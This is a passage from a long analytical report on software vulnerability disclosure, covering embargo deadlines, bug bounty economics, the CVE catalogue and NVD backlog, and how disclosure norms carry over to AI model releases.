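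There may have been good reasons to wait, such as overworked volunteers or a difficult fix. But a deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they believe the finder will publish. Project Zero convinced them by publishing on time, even when Microsoft needed just two more days, and by listing its exceptions. Anthropic's admission shows that it still felt bound by its rule, but vendors will have more reason to take the 30-day limit seriously once they see Anthropic enforce it.

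### Arguments for ending embargoes

Some open-source maintainers think even 30 days is far too long. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate among them in April. Jeremy Stanley handles flaw reports for large projects that already limited embargoes to 90 days, and new reports were overwhelming those projects. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

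Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people who ask a model similar questions should expect similar answers, so its discoveries are effectively public already. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers hold back a fix. He thought an attacker could find the same flaws by running a small model repeatedly. Tarreau now releases fixes quickly instead of embargoing them, but he stops short of the full disclosure that Bugtraq's members practised, leaving unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes.

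The Linux kernel project made this view a rule. Its documentation page *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to find a flaw to treat it as public and report it directly to the developers responsible, not to the private security list. Linux creator Linus Torvalds called flaws found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle noted that the maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree.

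This argument is strongest for software that many people are checking for flaws and whose maintainers can release a fix within days. It depends on attackers having already found any flaw that someone could find, which is too much to assume for obscure programs. Acting on it also gives everyone who depends on the maintainers' code less time to prepare.

### Arguments for keeping them

Red Hat needs that preparation time because it has to adapt and test fixes before its customers can install them. It still observes embargoes, releasing the details and the fix together on an agreed date, and discloses immediately if an embargo leaks. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Dirty Frag shows both the value and the weakness of this approach, because the distributions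 needed time to prepare but could not bind an outsider who had no agreement with them.

Greg Dahlman, a developer who joined Stanley's debate, thought shorter embargoes addressed the wrong problem. Language models have made flaws much easier to find, but patching has not become easier at the same rate, and changing a deadline does not fix that. He also answered Stanley's worry that using a model to write a patch might reveal the flaw to others. Linux distributions limit embargoes to 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. This reasonably answers the fear of a leak through training data, but two people could still find the same flaw by asking the same model to search the same code.

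In an abstract quoted in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), the former White House cybersecurity official Melissa Hathaway calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and large-scale patching more closely, and to invest in automated repair. This would address Dahlman's gap directly. But embargoes that involve more parties leak more easily, and the companies that handled Spectre and Meltdown did not even tell CERT.

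### Aim, procedure and number

Nearly everyone in this dispute still shares Project Zero's original aim of getting users a fix before attackers can hurt them. Tarreau wants to end embargoes and Red Hat wants to keep them, both for this reason.

Project Zero and Anthropic have also kept the basic procedure of coordinated disclosure with a deadline. Project Zero's version is now stricter, because a vendor can no longer gain time by promising a patch. The Linux kernel's maintainers have dropped the private stage for flaws found with AI. By the earlier definitions, this is adaptation rather than collapse, because they made the change openly and replaced the private stage with quick public repair.

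The 90-day deadline is being phased out. It lasted 12 years at Project Zero, partly because vendors and other finders had organised their work around it. Willis wanted a shorter limit in 2021 but worried about disrupting them. The precedent therefore delayed the change, but it also meant that both companies had a working rule to modify when language models made the old limit look dangerous, and neither had to persuade vendors again that finders may set deadlines.

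But on 5 December 2026, both companies still allowed 90 days for new reports. The cut that Willis expected for 2022 had no fixed date and never happened. This time vendors know the dates in advance, starting with Anthropic's on 1 January.

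## Did bug bounties become a lasting practice?

Google pays Project Zero's researchers a salary. Most people who reported flaws in the 1990s got only a line of thanks in the vendor's notice, and some were not mentioned.

On 10 October 1995, Netscape began offering cash for serious security flaws in a test version of its web browser and merchandise for lesser ones. Few vendors copied it, and the next big buyers were security companies. In 2002, iDefense began paying a few hundred dollars per flaw and alerting both its subscribers and the vendor. TippingPoint, which sold equipment for blocking network attacks, started a similar program, the Zero Day Initiative, in 2005. Both companies gave vendors the reports for free.

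In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), the researcher Charlie Miller described selling an attack on a common Linux program to a US government buyer for $50,000. In March 2009 Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced at a Vancouver conference that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". They argued that finding flaws was skilled work with a market price.

Google began paying the next year, at first between $500 and $1,337 for a flaw in its Chrome browser. Vela Nava (2016), in *Google Security Rewards*, explained that payment helped the company attract outsiders to slow, difficult problems that might otherwise get too little attention. Microsoft said in 2010 that it would not pay for individual flaws, but in June 2013 it began offering up to $100,000 for a new way around Windows' built-in defences and up to $11,000 for flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer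 11. Other buyers generally weren't paying for flaws in unfinished software, so Microsoft could get those reports early without outbidding anyone.

By then Bugcrowd and HackerOne were running bounties for other organisations, receiving the reports, checking them and handling payment. HackerOne ran Hack the Pentagon for the US Defense Department in April and May 2016. About 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws in the department's public websites. The department spent about $150,000, including about $75,000 in bounties. Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that an ordinary contractor would have charged more than $1 million.

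### What each side gives up

A vendor that offers a bounty is paying for a report it can act on and for time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. It pays only for results, so researchers go unpaid for searches that fail. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on each search, finds a payable flaw in one search out of four and earns $3,000 for it. She averages less than $19 an hour, and she earns nothing for a flaw that someone else reported first.

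In most programmes the researcher also gives up the freedom to publish without the vendor's consent, and that freedom is what put pressure on vendors under full disclosure. Such restrictions can be used to hide a breach, as Uber did after two hackers took data on 57 million of its riders and drivers in 2016. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and kept the breach secret for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

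Bug finders need legal protection as well as a fee. Anyone can test a program like WardList on her own computer, but testing a website means sending unexpected requests to someone else's computer, which may be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Reporting a bug can therefore mean admitting to a crime, unless the company offers a safe harbour, which is a published promise not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they stay within stated limits.

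In 2017 Kevin Finisterre told the drone maker DJI that it had exposed its private keys online. DJI said he had earned a $30,000 bounty. It then sent him a contract that he thought would silence him without protecting him, and a letter that mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He turned down the money and published his account.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, not prosecutors, although the US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. A safe harbour's limits can also conflict with the rules for getting paid. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no bounty because reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited. Getting that proof would have meant carrying out an attack, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026).

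### Did exploit brokers outbid the vendors?

An exploit broker buys working attacks and resells them, usually to governments, which want the underlying flaw to stay unfixed. The best-known brokers advertise their prices. The table compares their top offers for an iPhone attack with Apple's top offer for a flaw.

| Year | Broker's top advertised price | Apple's top bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1 million (Zerodium) | None |
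| 2016 | $1.5 million (Zerodium) | $200,000 |
| 2019 | $2 million (Zerodium) | $1 million |
| 2024–25 | $5–7 million (Crowdfense, 2024) | $2 million before bonuses (2025) |

The gap has grown in dollars but shrunk in proportion. The broker offered seven and a half times as much as Apple in 2016, and more recently about three times as much. Advertised prices also overstate what a seller can count on. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it agreed in 2013 to buy an attack on Adobe's Flash player for $45,000 in three instalments. Instalments let the buyer stop paying if the vendor fixes the flaw.

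Payouts from the big bounty programmes have grown, which suggests that brokers did not draw finders away in large numbers. Google paid more than $2 million in 2015 (Fortune, 2016). It paid 660 people $11.8 million in 2024 and 747 people $17.1 million in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest year, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026).

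These totals rule out a mass departure from bounty programs, but a few dozen people who can break into an iPhone could easily have left without noticeably changing them, and people who sell to brokers rarely announce it. Brokers' prices matter little to most other finders, because a flaw in one company's website, which the company can fix quickly, is worth little to a government. Higher stakes mostly raised prices for the most valuable flaws, and vendors responded by paying more for them.

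### Who earns the money, and what it buys

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than ten years with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after.

| Type of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after |
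|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 |

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. For severe flaws it was 55% divided by 230%, or 0.24. For exceptional reports it was 1.34, but there were so few of them that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 5.39. If the higher rewards caused the whole change, Google paid about $17,000 for each additional severe flaw, including the extra it paid for flaws it would have received anyway.

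The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but they included a small group of very productive people. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across a flaw while using a product and care little about the size of the bounty, while a minority are professionals who go where the pay is best. This fits an earlier study by Sridhar and Ng, which found that the number of reports to HackerOne's programmes typically rose little when bounties were higher.

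Google's two comparison programmes, where rewards had not changed, showed no significant rise, but Wang and colleagues do not rule out other causes. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found one for the most sensitive systems but no clear jump for severe flaws in general.

None of this measures how much harm bounties prevented. A bounty prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it before the vendor fixed it, and nobody can observe that directly. The evidence on cost is better. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner calculated in 2013 that Chrome and Firefox had each spent less than $600,000 on bounties over three years, Chrome for 501 flaws and Firefox for 190. They found that this compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time researchers.

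### How curl's reports went from worthless to accurate

curl is a free program for transferring data, and its code runs inside billions of devices. A small team maintains it. From 2019 its bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began asking language models to find flaws in curl and submitting whatever came back, including flaws that did not exist. During 2025 the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, so the maintainers had to read at least 20 reports to find one, where seven had once been enough. A false report took a minute to produce and could take hours to disprove.

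Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had hesitated to end the bounty because he thought that would put off some highly skilled researchers. The project ended it at the start of February 2026 and began taking reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *curl security moves again* (2026), on Stenberg's blog, calls the move to GitHub a mistake. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, but it still didn't pay for reports.

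By April the false reports had almost stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Better models probably explain why the remaining reports became accurate, since developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Ending the bounty may explain why some people stopped sending guesses, since Google's programme, which still paid, was still getting many invalid reports in autumn 2026.

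Accurate reports were a harder problem because the maintainers had to act on them. In October curl was getting about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help, and keeps only the worst ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the less severe flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it with a team close to being overwhelmed.

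Ten days later, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service rated 44 of them low and one medium. He thought other people with AI tools would probably have found them anyway. A project has less reason to pay strangers to search its code if a company will do it for free.

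### Who stopped paying, and who only changed the price

Smaller open-source projects lost their bounties partly because they had relied on others to fund them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pool of company donations that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding and fixing, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which makes widely used software for running web services, had relied on the pool since 2016. It paused its own program when that funding ended, according to its notice, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

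Some rich companies stopped too. According to Antipov's *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty* ("AI has destroyed the bug bounty", 2026), Intel, which had offered up to $100,000, ended payments in September. In October Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google had warned in March about hallucinated flaws, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026).

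In spring 2026 Google cut the basic reward for a common class of Chrome flaw to $500, and researchers complained that some rewards had fallen by 90%. It also raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and favoured kinds of flaw that AI tools have trouble finding. Google still expected its total payments to rise in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. On 13 October it quadrupled the basic Chrome rewards, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*.

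Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. Antipov (2026) reports in *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше* ("Find a vulnerability, get half as much") that GitHub halved rewards from 27 July and kept payments of $30,000 for only some researchers.

Bounty platforms tried to discourage bad reports. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for mass submission. Cantina asks for a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns money.

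Oyama and colleagues modelled how such rules affect the vendor. Honest researchers and attackers race to find the same flaws, but only the researchers have to follow the rules. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the vendor nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more of the flaws first. As reading becomes more expensive, the saving from fewer reports grows until it outweighs the cost of the extra break-ins.

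The point where the rules start to help is higher for vendors that would lose more in a break-in, so the rules are most likely to hurt the companies with the most at stake. A real company cannot use the model to find out which side of that point it is on, because the model's measure of reading costs has no real-world unit. The model also assumes a fixed bounty, and in the main examples a vendor that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the rules.

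### Bounties for AI models

AI developers adopted bounties quickly, but at first mainly for ordinary security flaws. In 2023 OpenAI offered $200 to $20,000 for flaws in ChatGPT and its API. It excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions) and most other complaints about the model's output. Google's 2023 programme covered theft of a model's weights and some attacks that use hidden instructions. In 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme, as its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes, but sent complaints about harmful content to its ordinary feedback channels.

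In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics, but only to people it invited. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes that programme as still invite-only and finds that existing AI bounties leave many kinds of risk uncovered. OpenAI has since opened a separate programme for abuse and safety risks.

### Is payment the norm?

Bounties have lasted for more than 15 years at Google and 13 at Microsoft, even as the amount a flaw can be worth has risen enormously. But they have worked more like a price than a norm, because when AI made ordinary flaws easy to find, buyers paid less for them and more for rare ones. Node.js and curl explained why they stopped paying, which suggests that some finders had come to expect money, but neither project treated payment as something it owed them.

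In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg responds to people who tell him to disregard anything found with AI. He says that pretending a proven vulnerability does not exist would come close to betraying curl's users. He also gives two less noble reasons, the project's reputation and contracts with customers who pay for secure releases. Rejecting a real flaw would not make it disappear, because someone else could still get it into the CVE catalogue.

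Accepting reports of security flaws is an older practice than paying for them, and it has continued without payment. In November 2016, a few months after Hack the Pentagon, the Defense Department opened a permanent channel for reporting flaws in any of its public websites and offered no money. The American directive and European law mentioned earlier require organisations to have a way of receiving reports, but not to pay for them. Under the distinction used earlier, accepting reports is the procedure and payment is one of its terms.

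Willingness to accept reports from strangers is now the weaker part of the norm. According to Oyama and colleagues, Node.js went furthest in restricting them, by blocking HackerOne submissions from new researchers with no record of valid reports. This is an understandable defence against junk reports, but it also shuts out someone whose first report is correct. That person would have to reach the maintainers another way, go through a coordinator such as CERT, publish the flaw or sell it.

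## Why has the CVE catalogue lasted, and what has threatened it?

People who deal with a security flaw need a common name for it, but in the 1990s each security tool used its own. The phf flaw that Jennifer Myers described on Bugtraq was "http-cgi-phf" in one company's scanner, "WWW phf attack" in a Cisco product and "http_escshellcmd" in a university database. An administrator with several tools had to work out by hand whether different alerts referred to the same flaw.

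MITRE had this problem when it tried to combine the results of several tools on its own network. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) proposed a common list that would give each flaw one name. Companies could keep their separate databases and record the common name beside their own. MITRE published the first 321 entries that September, and phf became CVE-1999-0067.

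Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that security companies immediately announced compatible products. Others hesitated. Marcus Ranum, the critic of published exploits, called the list a possible good start in Doty's *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (1999). But his team would have had to add over 500 entries to it before converting its own product, and he probably would not ask them to unless demand was huge. By January 2006, MITRE's compatibility programme covered more than 230 products and services, according to Shostack + Friends' *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006).

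A company has to do some conversion work to use shared names, but no company profits from calling phf something different from everyone else. In the earlier inequality, the gain from breaking the norm (G) is close to zero, and it stays there however dangerous the flaws become. Steve Christey had much less success with his later disclosure standard, under which vendors and finders each stood to lose something.

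### From a report to a database entry

A numbering authority is an organisation that may issue CVE identifiers for certain products. Suppose the vendor of WardList, the hospital program in the earlier example, is the numbering authority for its own products. On 12 January, after its engineers have reproduced the crash, the vendor reserves an identifier, which consists of the letters CVE, the year and a serial number. The public list shows only that the number has been reserved, so reserving it doesn't break the embargo.

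On 2 March the vendor includes the number in its notice to hospitals and publishes a record with a short description, the affected versions and a link to the notice. If it forgets to publish the record, hospitals will have a number they can't look up, and anyone can report the missing record to the CVE Program's secretariat at MITRE. If the vendor had not been a numbering authority, the researcher could have asked MITRE for a number through a web form, since MITRE is the authority of last resort.

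NIST, the US standards agency, then copies the record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For most of the database's history, NIST's analysts aimed to add a severity score from 0 to 10 and a machine-readable list of affected products. The scanner compares that list with the programs installed on the hospital's computers and warns the administrator about WardList.

### How people came to depend on the numbers

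American agencies encouraged this dependence. Mell and Grance's *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, NIST guidance replaced by a new edition in 2011, already described CVE as an emerging industry standard with wide acceptance. NIST opened the NVD in 2005 and built it on the CVE list. In November 2021 CISA began a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix them by set dates. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier.

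A company that abandoned CVE identifiers would now have to relabel its scanners, old records and customer reports, and would still need CVE numbers to read everyone else's notices. Switching would therefore be difficult, but as with QWERTY, the argument for lock-in also requires that a better alternative exists.

One rival to CVE was the Open Source Vulnerability Database, which volunteers started in the early 2000s. It had its own numbering and covered many flaws that CVE lacked, but its numbers did not become the ones that other people's tools used. It closed in 2016, after its maintainers had complained for years that companies used its data without supporting the project. Lock-in has therefore probably helped CVE last, though it also helped that CVE was free and good enough for most purposes.

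### Running out of digits

Until 2014 the serial number had four digits, which limited the catalogue to 9,999 flaws a year. As the annual total approached that limit, the programme's board considered three new formats. One always used eight digits, and another added a check digit to catch typing mistakes. The board chose the third, which kept four digits as the minimum and allowed more when needed, so every existing identifier remained valid.

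The new rule took effect on 1 January 2014, but MITRE issued the first longer numbers only in January 2015. Software makers needed the time because a program built for four digits might shorten CVE-2014-12345 to CVE-2014-1234, which identifies a different flaw. On 20 November 2026, cve.now's *A free CVE feed for agents* listed CVE-2026-133607, which is too long for the old format.

By the definitions used earlier, this was adaptation, because the board changed one of the terms, the number of digits, and kept the aim and procedure. The change was unusually easy for companies, which had to correct their software only once. Project Zero's deadline cuts are much more demanding because vendors have to write patches faster.

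### Vendors as judges of their own flaws

At first, MITRE issued most of the numbers itself. By early 2016 researchers were complaining that MITRE left requests unanswered for weeks or months, and Kurt Seifried, an engineer at Red Hat, started a rival numbering scheme. MITRE then recruited many more numbering authorities. By spring 2025 there were more than 450, including software companies, open-source projects, security firms and national agencies.

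This relieved the bottleneck but created a conflict of interest. A vendor that issues numbers for its own products decides first whether a report describes a vulnerability, and it may prefer to call the problem an ordinary bug. If the vendor refuses to issue a number, the finder can appeal and another authority may issue one, but a busy finder may not bother to appeal.

Outsiders can misjudge flaws too. In 2023 someone obtained a CVE number for an old bug in curl, and the NVD scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10, although curl's maintainers said it was not a security flaw. curl became a numbering authority in January 2024, largely to prevent such entries. The Linux kernel's developers did the same a month later, and they issue numbers for almost any bug fix that might affect security. Letting vendors assign their own numbers can therefore inflate the catalogue as well as shrink it.

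Some authorities put several flaws under one identifier, which saves work when there are hundreds to announce and makes a product look safer. An administrator then cannot tell which of the flaws a scanner has found or an attacker has used. The rules have said that authorities "should" give each flaw its own number. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a plan, made on 2 September, to change "should" to "must". The Board also wants a series of penalties for authorities that don't comply, ending with removal from the programme. MITRE's staff could once follow this practice by themselves, but it now needs enforcement because hundreds of organisations share it and some of them gain by grouping flaws.

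### A hundred thousand entries in a year

In February, FIRST (2026), an international association of security response teams, forecast that the catalogue would gain 59,427 entries in 2026. It raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (moda, 2026) from Taiwan's digital ministry. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 67,000 by mid-September. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two slightly different counts for November, one from the security company VulnCheck and one from the public counter CVE.ICU.

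| Date in 2026 | Figure | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| February | FIRST's forecast for the year | 59,427 (90% interval 30,012 to 117,673) |
| June | FIRST's revised forecast | About 66,000 |
| Mid-September | Published so far | Over 67,000 |
| 13 November | Published so far, by VulnCheck's count | 100,222 |
| 14 November | Published so far, by CVE.ICU's count | 97,664 |

CVE.ICU counted 48,150 new entries in all of 2025. Between mid-September and mid-November 2026, the catalogue grew by roughly 4,000 entries a week. If that continues, the year will end above even the top of FIRST's February forecast interval. On 19 November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited another forecast, of 96,000 entries by the end of the year, which was already out of date.

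These figures count records, which can increase without software getting any worse. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared the first four months with a monthly forecast and traced nearly all the records above the forecast to two numbering authorities, GitHub and VulnCheck, that had greatly increased their output. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Both explanations can be true, since someone has to file the flaws that AI tools find. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the total, so no single company's search explains the growth.

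VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, attackers now use about twice as many flaws, and defenders have to find them among twice as many records.

### What the national database no longer does

The catalogue kept up with this growth better than the NVD did, because hundreds of authorities write the records, whereas NIST's analysts had to examine every one. NIST fell behind in early 2024 and never cleared the backlog. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year but still fewer than were added that year. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

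On 15 April, the day Booth spoke, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every CVE entry. It still lists them all, but its analysts now give priority to certain groups, including flaws in critical software and those in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026) puts the exploited flaws first. NIST labels all other entries "lowest priority" and has no date for analysing them. It also set aside the unanalysed entries that reached the database before 1 March. Users can email NIST to ask for a particular entry to be analysed.

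The WardList entry is dated 2 March, so it just escapes that cut-off, but it must still meet the new criteria. If CISA learns of the break-in on 5 March and adds the flaw to its catalogue, NIST will put it near the front of the queue, though too late for the hospital that the gang attacked. If CISA does not learn of it, other hospitals' scanners may miss the flaw, even though it has a number and a patch, unless the vendor has supplied a machine-readable product list. Tom Alrich, who works on these lists, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records lack them.

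NIST also no longer routinely scores a flaw's severity if the numbering authority has already done so. This avoids duplicate work, but it means that a vendor that decides whether its own product has a flaw may also give the only official severity score.

### Who pays and who decides

CISA funds the CVE Program, and MITRE runs it under contract. Its board had 24 members in September 2026, including staff from CISA, NIST and MITRE, and from Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom and other companies that issue CVE numbers.

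On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the Board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes MITRE's statement that it had "identified incremental funding". According to CPO Magazine, Nick Andersen, who later took over CISA's cybersecurity work, called the episode a "workflow issue" with the paperwork and denied that anyone had meant to end the funding.

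Even if Andersen is right, a paperwork problem nearly stopped a service that thousands of organisations use every day. A committee of the US House of Representatives noticed the weakness in 2018 and recommended giving the programme its own budget line instead of relying on short contracts. Energy Central's commentary *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* puts the contract at only $40 million. Companies' dependence on CVE made its loss more damaging but did not make its funding safer, because they can use the identifiers without contributing, so each has reason to leave the bill to the American government.

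Several long-standing Board members had spent a year preparing to move the programme to a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, which they announced during the crisis. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) quotes their aim of "eliminating a single point of failure". CISA answered that leadership of the programme "belongs to this agency" and that private bodies have conflicts of interest. The concern about conflicts is reasonable, since many possible donors sell the products that the catalogue lists. But relying on one government is also risky, as the funding crisis of April 2025 had just shown.

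CISA has kept control so far. In 2026 Board member Pete Allor said the programme would be funded, and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans. The contract's terms remain largely hidden, even from Board members. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. Such a law would settle who is responsible for the catalogue, but CISA could still run short of money to run it.

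In September CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era", with better governance, wider participation, improved data systems and more reliable records. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that the plan was more the basis for a framework than a finished one. She pointed out that CISA could already publish many of the measures of success listed in the plan. Until it does, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the records are improving.

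### Rivals that keep the old numbers

The funding crisis also drew attention to alternatives outside the United States. In April 2025, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, launched GCVE, a decentralised system in which approved organisations issue numbers without getting them from a central body. GCVE includes existing CVE entries by changing the prefix on their numbers, so the phf flaw, CVE-1999-0067, becomes GCVE-0-1999-0067. In May, the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened a vulnerability database that gives flaws European identifiers but also lists their CVE numbers.

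Both were in use in September 2026, when Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, drew on European and CIRCL lists of exploited flaws alongside CISA's. It still used CVE records to count new vulnerabilities. Neither rival has replaced CVE, and users of either can keep using CVE numbers. The rivals compete with MITRE and CISA but rely on the format that MITRE created.

If MITRE closed the programme, CVE-1999-0067 would still refer to the phf flaw, because the number appears in too many tools and documents for anyone to change it. But new flaws would need numbers from somewhere else. During the scare in April 2025, VulnCheck reserved 1,000 CVE numbers in case the supply stopped, enough for about eight days at that year's rate. After that, someone would have had to take over the numbering with everyone else's agreement. If several bodies had instead each given the same flaws their own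 names, administrators would have gone back to matching alerts by hand.

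## How far does evidence from software flaws apply to AI releases?

AI researchers were comparing model releases to the disclosure of software flaws before anyone had checked how well the comparison worked. In 2019 OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were harmless. When his own team published CTRL, he wrote that such models did carry dangers, and that this was a reason to publish them, as in security research.

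Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used these examples to argue that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from software security along with its vocabulary. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the vendor has had time to write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe saw no reason to assume the same of AI research.

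### Who gains from publication?

Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Published weights are especially useful to people who could run a model but could not afford to train it.

Defenders benefit if they learn something new and can turn it into a defence that reaches the people who need it, which isn't always possible. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

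The comparison can be put in symbols. Let H be the harm that attackers could do, a the fraction of it that publication adds by helping them, and d the fraction it removes by helping defenders. Publication then changes the expected harm by

H × (a − d).

If a is 5% and d is 2%, publishing adds harm equal to 3% of H. People may not notice that when H is small, but it could be disastrous when H is ten thousand times larger. As Shevlane and Dafoe put it, greater potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad. A field could therefore publish everything for years, see little damage, and still have the wrong norm for stronger models. A norm of secrecy would be equally wrong if d were larger than a, because defenders would lack help they needed.

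Shevlane and Dafoe expected defence to be harder in AI than in software because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detection also has limits; when the Grover team removed the generated articles that its detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They did not settle whether to publish, because they left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress.

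Their examples come from a time when fake text and fake voices were the main worry. A model that finds software flaws is different, because defenders can run it too and patch what it finds. One publication norm is therefore unlikely to suit every AI ability.

They also rejected the argument that withholding research is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. They wrote that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for anyone designing a norm, but less useful to a laboratory acting alone, as OpenAI was when two students published their copy of its model.

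### A browser bug, open weights and restricted access

| Question | Browser bug | Open weights | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | A safer new version, which leaves old copies unchanged | New filters, retraining or withdrawal |
| How does it spread? | Often through automatic updates | Only to users who choose to switch | To everyone at once |
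| Would attackers have the knowledge or the model anyway? | Often, and more often now that AI finds bugs | Only if they could train, steal or download something similar | Only if they could train, steal or download something similar |

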